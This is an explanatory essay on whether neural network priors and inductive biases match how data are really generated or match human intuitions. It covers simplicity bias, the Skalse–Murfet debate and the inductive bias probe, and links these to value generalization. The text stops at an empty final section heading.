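# Whether neural network priors track reality or human intuitions, and why value generalization depends on it

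## Two claims about how a network extends what it has learned

A neural network is a program that computes its outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters until the outputs fit a collection of examples, such as labeled photographs or answers that people have rated. The examples can't cover every photograph or question the network will be given. When it gets a new one, its output depends partly on the examples and partly on the network itself. Researchers call this step from seen cases to unseen ones generalization.

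The network's own contribution is largely its prior, the weight it gives to each possible rule before it is trained on the data at hand. Optimists make two claims about the priors of neural networks. The first, fit to the world, is that the prior favours the rules by which data are really generated. The second, agreement with people, is that the prior favours the rules people would favour if they saw the same data. These claims are easy to confuse, but one can be true without the other. Which of them holds matters for value generalization, which is how preferences or goals learned from training examples extend to situations unlike them. Developers face this problem when they train a network on examples of good conduct and then rely on it in circumstances the examples didn't cover.

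### Why examples never settle the rule

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Learners see a single valid string, "1,2 -> 3", and have to suggest another one that follows the same rule. One reads the string as counting upwards and answers "3,4 -> 5". Another assumes that valid strings share characters with the first one and answers "3,4 -> 3". Both answers fit the evidence. A further example might eliminate one of these two rules, but other rules would still fit as well as the one that remained.

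Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use bowls of oatmeal to count the rival rules that fit a learner's data. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for which kinds taste good. After the learner has tasted six of the eight kinds, four rules still fit, one for each way of labelling the last two. Whatever the learner predicts for those two, one of the four rules makes it right about both, one makes it wrong about both, and two make it right about one. Its average accuracy across the four rules is therefore one half, the same as random guessing.

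The no free lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s, extends this to learning in general. No learner does better than another on unseen cases when performance is averaged over all possible functions. A method that continues the pattern in its data is, on average, no more accurate than one that predicts that the pattern will break.

This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the average counts every function equally and nearly all possible functions have no pattern. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Wolpert does not claim that equal weighting is correct either, and Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) uses it to illustrate that a learner's performance is an inner product of two lists of numbers, one describing the learner and one describing the world. An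 inner product is the sum of the products of matching entries, so a learner does well when its large entries line up with the world's. Showing that the world is orderly is therefore not enough to vindicate a particular learner. One also has to show that the learner is biased towards the same kind of order.

### Prior, inductive bias and pretraining

Such a leaning is called an inductive bias. Tom Mitchell defined it in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, 2025). In a neural network, this includes the wiring and the details of the training procedure. Mitchell also proved that a learner without an inductive bias can do no better than memorise.

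A prior is narrower, since it has to be a probability for each rule. The advantage of the narrower notion is that Bayes' theorem then tells us exactly what data can and cannot do. For two rules A and B and some data D:

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If both rules predict the data equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the odds between them stay at their prior value. More examples of the same kind would not change the odds. Networks do not apply Bayes' theorem, but it may approximate their training decently. *Neural Redshift* (2024) cites preliminary experiments in which the chance that training ends at a given function was proportional to the chance that random parameters produce that function.

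Random parameters also give the clearest picture of the initial prior, the prior of an untrained network. If we fix the architecture (the wiring) and draw the parameters at random many times, the initial prior is how often the network computes each function. Some functions turn up often and others practically never. On most measurements the prior favours simple functions, and for image networks it also favours useful ones. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) describes work by Ulyanov and colleagues in which convolutional networks, an architecture designed for pictures, could remove noise from photographs and fill in missing patches without first training on any collection of photographs. In a related test, passing small photographs through an untrained convolutional network raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 54% to 71%.

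Most networks in use today have a second kind of prior, which is learned. Developers first train them on broad data (pretraining) and then on a narrower set for a particular use (fine-tuning). The learned prior is whatever a network brings to a new task after pretraining. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) pretrain networks on sequences of coin flips, where every degree of bias in the coin is equally common. After ten heads in a row, the ideal predictor for this data gives an eleventh head a probability of 11/12, or about 92%. If the pretraining data had come from only two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, the ideal predictor would give about 80% after the same ten heads and never go above 80%. Genewein and colleagues warn that large commercial models may fall short of this ideal, since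 their data and capacity are limited and users can give them inputs unlike anything in pretraining.

So a finding about untrained networks may not carry over to pretrained ones. Griffiths and colleagues argue that pretraining can even leave a network with entirely different inductive biases. An earlier paper, *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), observed a change in the biases of RoBERTa, a language model (a network trained to predict text). The experiment trained RoBERTa on a new task using examples that fitted a grammatical rule and a superficial one equally well, then tested it on examples where the two rules gave different answers. Pretraining could shift RoBERTa towards the grammatical rule, but only with a great deal of pretraining data.

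A prior matters most when data are scarce. In *Pre-Train Your Loss* (2022), an image classifier with a learned prior and one without were compared on the same ten-way sorting task:

| Training images | Error with learned prior | Error without |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| 1,000 | 24.9% | 44.9% |
| 50,000 | 4.3% | 4.8% |

Enough data can make the prior irrelevant, but only for questions the data bear on. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) mentions a classifier that could tell oranges from avocados by colour alone. It would make no mistakes on ripe fruit, and more ripe fruit would teach it nothing. Showing it a green orange would be an example of distribution shift, in which the inputs in use come from a different source than the training data did. Such inputs are out of distribution, and the mathematical guarantees for machine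 learning mostly do not extend to them. They expose the part of the rule that the data never tested, which the prior supplied.

### Two standards for a good prior

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems share a good deal of structure and that the inductive biases of neural networks are well aligned with it. This is one of the plainest statements of the claim of fit to the world, which does not involve people.

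To check whether a network's prior agrees with people's, we need to measure the human prior, and psychologists have ways to do this. Wu, Meder and Schulz (2024), in *Unifying Principles of Generalization*, use the example of someone who has learned the word "sandwich" from paninis and subs, extends it confidently to a grilled cheese, and hesitates over a hot dog. A leading family of models explains such judgments using a probability distribution over possible category boundaries. On this account, the human prior is the same kind of object as a network's prior, so one can ask how much they differ.

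Even careful writers still merge the two standards. In a 2023 post, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse objected to a theorem that certain learners will have low expected error. He pointed out that the expectation is relative to the learner's own prior, so we learn very little from the theorem unless we separately believe that this prior matches the one "that we, as humans, have" about the problems we are likely to face in the real world.

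This is a fair criticism of the theorem, but it relies on people's expectations about how problems are distributed. Whether a network's predictions come true depends on the actual distribution, which those expectations only estimate. In the discussion under the post, Skalse instead assumed that functions with short descriptions are more likely to generate real data, which he called an assumption about the world that mathematics cannot establish. Substituting people's expectations for the actual distribution does little harm to his argument if those expectations are roughly accurate. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, granted much of the criticism and added that nobody understands what "natural" data means. That word has the same ambiguity, since data can be natural because they are common in the world or because they seem ordinary to us.

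A formula keeps the standards apart. Let P be the distribution from which tasks and their data come, and let Q be the distribution with which a learner predicts them. Score each prediction by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to what then happened. Genewein and colleagues show that the learner's expected total loss exceeds that of the best predictor ignorant of the particular task by

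KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)],

where x runs over all possible sequences of data. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when Q equals P. Now put the world's distribution in the place of P, and the formula gives the price the network pays for a prior that misfits reality. Put the human distribution there, and it gives the price the network would pay if people's verdicts were the right answers. Either number can be zero while the other is large.

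Some invented figures show how large the gap can get. (Real experiments on shape and texture exist, with numbers of their own.) Suppose training leaves two rules open: an object's class goes with its shape, or it goes with its surface texture. The network picks texture with probability 0.8. People pick it with probability 0.1. Texture is in fact the true rule in 0.7 of cases. If the picks are independent, the network is right with probability

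0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62,

and it matches people with probability

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.

Both sums are Wolpert's inner product, but the second list differs. The network matches the world 62% of the time and agrees with people 26% of the time. People would match the world only 34% of the time. Giving this network the human prior would raise its agreement with people to 82% and cut its accuracy about the world to 34%.

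The divergences differ even more. If the shape and texture of one test picture point to different labels, its label reveals the rule and no further loss follows. The extra loss is then about 0.03 in natural-log units against the world and 1.15 against people, some forty times as much. Accuracy and agreement with people depend on the independence assumption. If the picks were correlated but had the same overall frequencies, accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 90% and agreement anywhere from 10% to 30%, because priors that look similar on average may still differ on individual cases.

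### The four combinations

A prior can meet both standards, either one alone, or neither.

| | Agrees with people | Disagrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the world | Fits both: a language model links words that stand close together, as real languages tend to do | Fits only the world: an image network finds real patterns in airline-delay tables redrawn as pictures |
| Does not fit the world | Agrees only with people: a language model asked for random numbers says 7 too often | Fits neither: a curve-fitting program favours a complicated curve where a simple one would do |

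There is good reason to expect many priors to fit both reality and human intuitions. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) argues that human thinking is adapted to the surroundings people live in, and that people then shape those surroundings to suit themselves. Human-like biases help a machine that works there for both reasons. Language may be the clearest case, because people both produce the data and judge the results. According to *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), the biases of language models seem to match real properties of language, though the article does not claim that the models share every human bias. Lange and Kording's argument does not imply a perfect fit, since they describe human causal models as good enough for action and note that people will see causes that are not there to get a workable story.

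The overlap has less to support it outside human surroundings. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data on airline delays and advertising clicks into images and trained convolutional networks on them. The networks generalized, even though the images had no spatial structure and would presumably look like static to a person.

Skalse constructed the curve-fitting program in the table to show that a learner can satisfy the assumptions of the theorem he was criticising and still be biased towards needlessly complicated polynomials. He expects such curves to predict badly, and people find them implausible.

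Random numbers are the opposite case from the airline tables. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports that language models fine-tuned to be helpful favour 7 and avoid repeating numbers, two habits that psychologists documented in people decades ago. The models had to produce ten whole numbers between 0 and 10, and only about one in 650 fair sequences of that length has no repeats. Pretrained models without this fine-tuning also chose 7 most often, but much less strongly. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) found that the lack of randomness persisted even at settings that should spread out a model's choices. Matching people is an error here because the standard is a fair draw. It is much less clear that anything besides human judgment could be the standard for values.

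## Why networks prefer simple functions, and whether the world rewards it

An untrained network's preference for simple functions leads to good predictions only if the functions worth learning also tend to be simple, and we can't find that out by measuring the network.

### From parameters to functions

Once we fix every parameter of a network, it computes a single function, with one output for each possible input. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the parameters to the function that results. Many settings lead to the same function. If we swap two units in a layer along with all their connections, for example, the parameters change and every output stays the same. Some functions have far more settings behind them than others, which makes the initial prior uneven. In symbols, the prior probability of a function f is

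P(f) = ∫ 1[N(Θ) = f] P_par(Θ) dΘ,

where Θ is the full list of parameters and P_par is the distribution that supplies their random values. The bracket equals 1 when the network N with parameters Θ computes f, and 0 otherwise. P(f) is therefore the share of random settings that give f.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, start from an upper limit on this share:

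P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The constants a and b depend on the network and the measure of complexity, but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit. This exponential decrease is the simplicity bias, which resembles Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations.

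No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every function, so Mingard and colleagues use a stand-in. They write the function's outputs as a string of 0s and 1s, with the inputs in a fixed order, and measure the string's Lempel-Ziv complexity, which goes up each time a new pattern appears. The string 0011 repeated eight times scores low, while the results of 32 coin flips usually score high.

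A comment under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* sketches why such a limit should hold. Suppose a function takes up 1/1,024 of the space of possible parameters. We can describe it by describing the network and then halving the space ten times, recording each time which half to keep. This takes ten bits on top of the description of the network, so the function can't be much more complex than that total. A function with no short description must therefore take up a small share of the space.

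The same argument covers any map that is itself easy to describe, including one that fits polynomials to data. It also sets only an upper limit on each function's share. Simple functions may have tiny shares too, and a map could satisfy the limit while giving most of its space to a few useless functions. We need experiments to find out whether networks do better than this.

### Changing the strength of the bias

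Mingard and colleagues chose a problem in which the possible functions can be counted. A Boolean function of seven inputs gives a yes or no for each of 2⁷ = 128 cases, so there are 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10³⁸ such functions. The researchers trained networks on 64 of the cases and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training set perfectly, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the test.

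Earlier work had found that networks favour simple Boolean functions. But researchers could not change the strength of this bias much, so some other property of the networks might have been responsible for their success. Mingard and colleagues varied the bias by using tanh, an S-shaped curve that each unit can apply to its total input. When the starting weights of a deep tanh network vary widely, the network enters what physicists call a chaotic regime, and its simplicity bias weakens. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), the preprint of the same paper, shows that the bias disappears in the limit of infinite width, depth and weight spread, where every function is equally likely.

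Their networks had ten layers of 40 units, and they varied the spread (standard deviation) of the starting weights from 1 to 8. Networks with a spread of 1 made far fewer test errors on simple target functions than those with a spread of 8, but both did badly on very complex ones. Across 1,000 training runs per target, the function that networks with a spread of 1 learned most often was usually simpler than the target, while networks with a spread of 8 typically learned functions that were more complex. Networks that use ReLU, a more popular curve that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, resembled the tanh networks with a spread of 1 whatever their starting weights.

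The networks with a spread of 8 still favoured simplicity enormously. This result surprised me least in principle, though its measured size is the most striking.

Mingard and colleagues estimated that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the average function has a probability of only 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so even one of the simplest would turn up only about once in thirty trillion random draws.

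The reason this is not enough is that complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−aK), then together they have

P(K) ≈ 2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K).

When a = 1, the two factors cancel and a random network is about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity, so the data can determine the level. With a = 0.8, functions of complexity 100 would together be about a thousand (2¹⁰) times as probable as functions of complexity 50. Many of the more complex functions would fit the training data by accident and fail on the test. Mingard and colleagues found that P(K) was nearly flat at a spread of 1 and heavily weighted towards complex functions at a spread of 8.

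A simplicity bias can also be too strong, making complex functions hard to learn even when they are correct. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), describes the right strength as one that follows Zipf's law, under which a function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank. The second most probable function is half as probable as the first, and the third is a third as probable. Mingard proves that a prior of this shape is necessary for efficient learning. It can't be sufficient, because Zipf's law fixes how quickly the probabilities fall but not which functions come first. Two networks could both obey it and rank the functions in opposite orders, and at most one of them would suit a given world.

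### Whether training follows the prior

Developers train large networks with stochastic gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the error on batches of examples. They don't draw random parameters until a setting fits. Gradient descent could have its own strong bias toward certain functions, in which case we could learn little about trained networks from the initial prior.

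A natural comparison for gradient descent is Bayesian sampling, which draws random settings and discards any that get a training example wrong. Each surviving function turns up in proportion to P(f). An earlier paper by Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis compared the two procedures on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews, using several architectures. Gradient descent found functions with roughly the same probabilities as Bayesian sampling.

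The Boolean experiment allowed a further check. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all cases survives m training examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. Averaging over training sets S of size m gives

P(f | S) ≈ P(f) (1 − ε)^m / P(S),

where P(S) is the chance that random parameters fit the whole training set. A function that is wrong 10% of the time has about a 0.1% chance of surviving 64 examples. Mingard and colleagues grouped functions by complexity, multiplied the two factors, and compared the result with what 1,000 trained networks had learned. The prediction captured the main trends for both weight spreads and for three different targets. Since it used no information about gradient descent, most of the difference between the good networks and the bad ones must already have been present in their priors.

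They also trained networks on real images, using 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. Test error again rose as the weights became more spread out. When they corrupted a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the strongly biased networks shrank. These networks are too large for the full Bayesian calculation, so this part of the case relies on the similarity between these results and the Boolean ones.

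The match between training and sampling is only approximate. In one study cited in the preprint, changing only the batch size changed accuracy by up to 5%. Mingard's thesis finds that the approximation works for wide networks but fails when training substantially changes a network's internal features. Mingard and colleagues also expect that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from the optimizer's biases. Their explanation addresses why large networks generalize at all, and it isn't a full account of what a modern language model will do with a new case.

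### Simple by which measure?

Skalse, a co-author of the comparison with Bayesian sampling, used these results in his dispute with Daniel Murfet over singular learning theory. The theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, assigns each point in parameter space a learning coefficient, which is roughly the number of parameters that affect the model's behavior near that point. Given enough data, a Bayesian learner ends up at points that fit it well and have a low coefficient. Some introductions to the theory suggested that this is why networks find simple functions.

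Skalse's answer was the curve-fitting program already mentioned, which has 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

Suppose the only data point is x = 1, f(x) = 1. The constant function f(x) = 1 and the function f(x) = x⁴ both fit. Skalse claimed that x⁴ has the lower coefficient, because there are more ways to change the parameters around it without changing the function. If so, the theory can't explain why networks, unlike this program, favour simple functions.

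Murfet was not sure that the coefficients came out this way. He was looking at an earlier version of the example, with the data point at zero, but his doubt also applies to the corrected version. The product of the last five parameters must be near 1 to approximate x⁴ and near 0 to approximate the constant function. The second condition is easier to meet because one small factor is enough. If the inputs vary enough to tell the polynomials apart, the two learning coefficients are equal, and the constant function has a slightly larger volume of parameters near it.

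Skalse's general point still holds, because other models do favor the more complicated function. One is f(x) = θ³ + (1 − θ³)x⁴, which passes through the data point for every θ. It computes x⁴ at θ = 0 and the constant function at θ = 1. θ can be up to 0.1 away from 0 before θ³ changes by more than 0.001, but only about 0.0003 away from 1. The more complicated function therefore has a range of θ about 300 times as wide. Murfet granted that models like this exist.

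Murfet replied that Skalse had mixed up two kinds of complexity. Kolmogorov complexity is meant to be a property of the function itself, regardless of the learner. The learning coefficient is relative to a model, and measures how hard it is to refine an almost correct setting of that model's parameters. Skalse said this was his complaint, because complexity relative to the model doesn't tell us how well the model will generalize. Murfet thought the theory comes close to explaining how models with too many parameters can generalize at all, but agreed that it is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on real data. Skalse accepted that his example was pathological and that low learning coefficients probably do go with simplicity in neural networks. By the end, they disagreed mainly about which line of research was more promising.

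Real networks also show that a function can be low in one kind of complexity and high in the other. In the preprint, Mingard and colleagues discuss a function of five inputs whose outputs are 1001 repeated eight times, which means it outputs 1 whenever the last two inputs are the same. This rule is very simple, yet it did not appear once in 100 million random draws of a network's parameters. Parity, which is 1 when the number of 1s in the input is odd, is another short rule, and networks trained on part of its table can do worse than chance on the rest. So a network's simplicity bias favours only some simple functions.

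People's intuitive sense of simplicity is a third kind. Skalse said he had a "pre-theoretic" notion in mind, and that x² just looks like a less plausible guess than 0. He also wrote that explaining generalization means explaining how a network's bias aligns with human priors, which he thought computational complexity largely captures. Another commenter supposed that a small network generates reality. Skalse asked whether this meant that networks share our prior about the world, and the commenter answered that it was an assumption about the world itself.

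### From simple to true

P(S), the chance that random parameters fit the training set, lets us discuss a prior's success without mentioning simplicity. Mingard and colleagues use a bound that puts the test error at no more than about −ln P(S) / m, where m is the number of training examples. If random parameters fit 64 examples once in a million draws, the bound is about 22%. If they fit no more often than coin flips would, the bound is 69%, which is worse than guessing and therefore uninformative. A simplicity bias helps only when it raises P(S), which happens only when the data follow a rule that is simple for the network.

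Skalse's assumption that simple functions usually fit real-world data has some support from physics. Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick, whose argument Mingard and colleagues cite, argue that deep learning works because the laws of physics tend to produce mathematically simple functions. The halving argument gives another reason, since it applies to many processes besides neural networks. If nature turns random inputs into outcomes by a fixed and simple procedure, complex outcomes should be rare in nature too. Images are also less varied than they could be. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, but by one estimate the dataset has only about 15 effective dimensions. For CIFAR-10, the figures are 3,072 pixel values and 35 effective dimensions.

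Goldblum and colleagues cite this kind of shared structure to argue that a few architectures can serve a wide range of problems. Mingard and colleagues go further and suggest that the success of networks across the sciences must reflect "something deep about the structure of the natural world".

None of this shows that the simpler of two rules is more likely to be true in a particular case. A 1987 theorem published under the title "Occam's Razor" doesn't prove the principle, though people often read it that way. As the preprint points out, the theorem's guarantee comes from considering only a small number of rules, so a small set of very complicated rules would have the same guarantee. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos has argued that when two models fit the training data equally well, there is no reason in advance to expect the simpler one to predict better. The low dimensionality of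 images doesn't show that simpler rules are more likely to be true either, because the rule connecting inputs to labels can be complicated even when the inputs are simple.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues for distrusting simple solutions to hard problems. The problems people bring to machine learning took evolution millions of years to solve and have puzzled engineers for decades, so if a trivial rule seems to solve one, it probably depends on some accident of the training data. This argument seems sensible for recognizing objects, though some hard problems do have short solutions that nobody had thought of.

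### When another bias works better

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) test the assumption in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by looking for tasks where a different bias gives better predictions. They change only the network's activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, is largely responsible for the simplicity bias. They replace it with a curve made of straight segments joining about 50 adjustable points, which can take almost any shape.

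An inner loop trains a fresh network while the curve stays fixed. An outer loop then adjusts the curve to reduce the network's error on held-out examples, and the process repeats with new starting weights and a new split of the data. The finished curve can replace ReLU in later training runs. To measure a trained network's complexity, Teney and colleagues move in a straight line from one training example to another and add up how much the output rises and falls along the way.

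On ordinary image classification the search found almost nothing to improve. Starting from ReLU, it arrived at a curve very like GeLU, a smooth variant that developers already use widely. The picture changed when the same networks had to give their answer as a number on a scale, with the ten classes numbered 0 to 9:

| Images | Accuracy with ReLU | Accuracy with learned curve |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 76.7% | 79.7% |
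| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 42.9% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 16.1% | 22.6% |

The better networks computed more complex functions, but their learned activation functions were fairly specialized. The one learned on house numbers cut accuracy on handwritten digits to 61.0%, and a single activation function learned on all four datasets beat ReLU by only 0.4 points on average.

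Teney and colleagues also tested networks on 16 tables of real data, where neural networks often lose to decision trees, which split the data with a series of yes-or-no questions. Learned curves closed the gap, and separate curves for each column sometimes put the networks ahead. The best level of complexity varied from table to table, and ReLU did well on some. The gains were largest on 22 algorithmic tasks, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 27. Networks using one curve learned on all the tasks together averaged 61.5% accuracy, against 19.9% with ReLU. On the remainder task, learned curves also cut training time about tenfold.

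The networks were small, and every experiment ran on one laptop, so the gains may not carry over to large models. Teney and colleagues also accept that the simplicity bias works well on average. The results on algorithmic tasks are evidence against ReLU networks' preference for smooth functions more than against Occam's razor, because the true rule was short but jagged. Adding two numbers and taking the remainder requires only a very short program. It counts as complex here only because its output jumps up and down as the inputs change. The curves that learned it best looked like sine waves, which are easy to describe even though they constantly rise and fall.

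### What labels from people can show

The results on images are harder to interpret. ReLU suits image classification, and Teney and colleagues say this is "not accidental", because researchers settled on it by trial and error while trying to do well on such tasks. The match is therefore partly a product of selection, which makes it much weaker evidence about the world than if the architecture had come before the benchmarks.

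A second problem is that people chose the categories in CIFAR-10, such as frogs and trucks, and decided which photographs belong in each. A network that predicts these labels well has matched a human way of sorting pictures. It has probably matched something in the world too, since frogs differ from trucks, but we can't separate the two using its score. If the labellers had consistently mistaken one animal for another, a network that repeated their mistake would score higher than one that identified the animal correctly. With film reviews, the label records whether the reviewer liked the film, so there is no fact about the film for the network to get right.

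The same problem affects some of the evidence against the simplicity bias. In the numbered version of CIFAR-10, dogs are 5, frogs are 6 and horses are 7. Nothing in nature puts a frog between a dog and a horse, so a network's difficulty with this scale is difficulty with a numbering that people made up. Teney and colleagues set out to show that the bias can be wrong for a task, and the result does show this, but it is weak evidence that natural processes are complex.

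Data whose labels come from events or instruments are a better test of whether the bias fits the world. One of the 16 tables covers electricity prices, where the market determines the labels instead of a human labeller. Ordinary ReLU networks did worst of the models that Teney and colleagues compared in detail on this table. This is weak evidence, because it is only one table and they chose tabular data expecting the simplicity bias to do badly there. The scientific successes that Mingard and colleagues mention suggest that the bias does fit the world, and many of those also involve measured outcomes. But scientists choose which problems to give to a network and hear more about the ones that worked, so we can't infer from a list of successes how often the bias fits. Measuring that would require sampling prediction problems without regard to whether networks were likely to solve them, and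 scoring the answers against what happened.

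## Whether pretraining teaches a network how the data are really produced

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters, so pretraining replaces a network's initial prior with a learned one. Fine-tuning may need only a few small steps to learn a rule that reuses what pretraining has built, but a small dataset may not be enough to teach a rule that needs something different. The learned prior should therefore fit the world well if pretraining has taught the network the process that generates the data.

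Good predictions don't show that a network has learned how the data are really produced. Training penalises wrong predictions, so two networks that predict equally well get the same score, however they do it. In astronomy, for example, Johannes Kepler found in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict their positions almost perfectly. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity. Both accounts give the same position for Mars next month, but only Newton's gives the force on it.

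### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned this difference into a test, the inductive bias probe, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (A foundation model is a network pretrained for many later uses.) The test requires a known mechanism, described by a set of states and a rule that assigns each input to a state. In their simplest case, the lattice, an agent moves along a line of five positions. An input is a list of moves (left, right or stay), and the state is the agent's position after the last move.

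The probe then works as follows:

1. Pretrain a network to predict the next move in a large collection of lists.
2. Give each position a label of 0 or 1 at random, and make a dataset of 100 lists with the labels of their final positions.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on this dataset and record its predictions for other lists.
4. Repeat with 100 such datasets, starting from the same pretrained network each time.

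The labels are arbitrary, so the probe doesn't grade single predictions as right or wrong. It checks whether the predictions go together as the mechanism requires. Lists that end in the same position should get the same label, and lists that end in different positions should often get different ones. Vafa and colleagues measure the two properties separately:

R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

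D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

Four short lists show how the scores work. All of them start at position 1.

| List | Moves | Final position |
|---|---|---|
| A | right, stay, stay | 2 |
| B | stay, stay, right | 2 |
| C | right, right, stay | 3 |
| D | stay, right, right | 3 |

Suppose the datasets use all four ways of labelling positions 2 and 3 equally often. A learner that tracks position always gives A and B the same label, and likewise C and D, so its R-IB is 1. It gives the two positions different labels half the time, so its D-IB is 0.5, which is the correct value when labels are random.

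A learner that looks only at the last move groups A with C and B with D. If the labels of its two groups vary in the same way, A and B match half the time and R-IB falls to 0.5. Among the pairs that end in different positions, A–C and B–D always match while A–D and B–C match half the time, so D-IB is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. A learner that gives every list the same label gets an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0, so the probe needs both scores. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

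Many researchers instead train a simple model to read the state from the network's internal activity. This can show that the information is there, but not that the network relies on it when learning something new.

### Accurate orbits and the wrong law of gravity

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to continue sequences of planets' positions. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets had stopped.

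The probe gave a very different result. The target outputs in the small datasets were simple functions of the relevant state, which here consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The fine-tuned networks often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force, which under Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r². They ran a symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits, on the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems. One search returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include the distance. The other four returned four different formulas, all wrong. The same search found Newton's law all five times when it was run on the predictions of a simple nearest-neighbour method that had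 been given the true states.

A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a heavy sun, so the force can't be worked out from the positions alone. That doesn't explain the network's wrong force law, because the experiment supplied two true forces from each test orbit, which left only the distance to account for. Vafa and colleagues also pretrained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move, but the recovered law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

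### What pretraining did change

The lattice and the board game Othello allow a comparison between pretrained and untrained networks. In Othello, two players place tiles on a board of 64 squares, and the state is the whole board. After pretraining, all five architectures that Vafa and colleagues tested predicted legal moves every time on the lattice and more than 99% of the time in Othello. The table gives the scores of three of these architectures before and after pretraining.

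| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

So pretraining taught these networks something about how the data are produced. On the lattice, all five architectures got better at treating lists alike when they ended in the same position. But in Othello, all five got worse at telling different boards apart.

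This is probably because different boards can have the same legal moves, and a network can predict a legal move without telling those boards apart. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. Every architecture showed a gap in the same direction, on the lattice as well. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction often had tiles in the wrong places but the right set of legal moves. Pretraining had taught the network the parts of the mechanism it needed to predict legal moves.

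The transformer's partial knowledge of the board was still useful, as pretraining raised its accuracy from 75% to 96% on the new task of identifying which colour has more tiles. The D-IB and R-IB scores also depend on the probe's settings. With 500 fine-tuning examples instead of 100, the transformer's D-IB in Othello rose to 0.85 and its R-IB fell to 0.58, so no single score should be read as the share of the mechanism that a network has learned.

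Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting the sun, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. Across five solar systems, the predictions were mostly poor. The models' training text surely included Newton's law many times, so the problem was more in applying the law to unlabelled numbers than in learning it. The test involved no fine-tuning, and all three models date from 2025, so it is weak evidence about today's much stronger models.

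### When the better predictor is further from the mechanism

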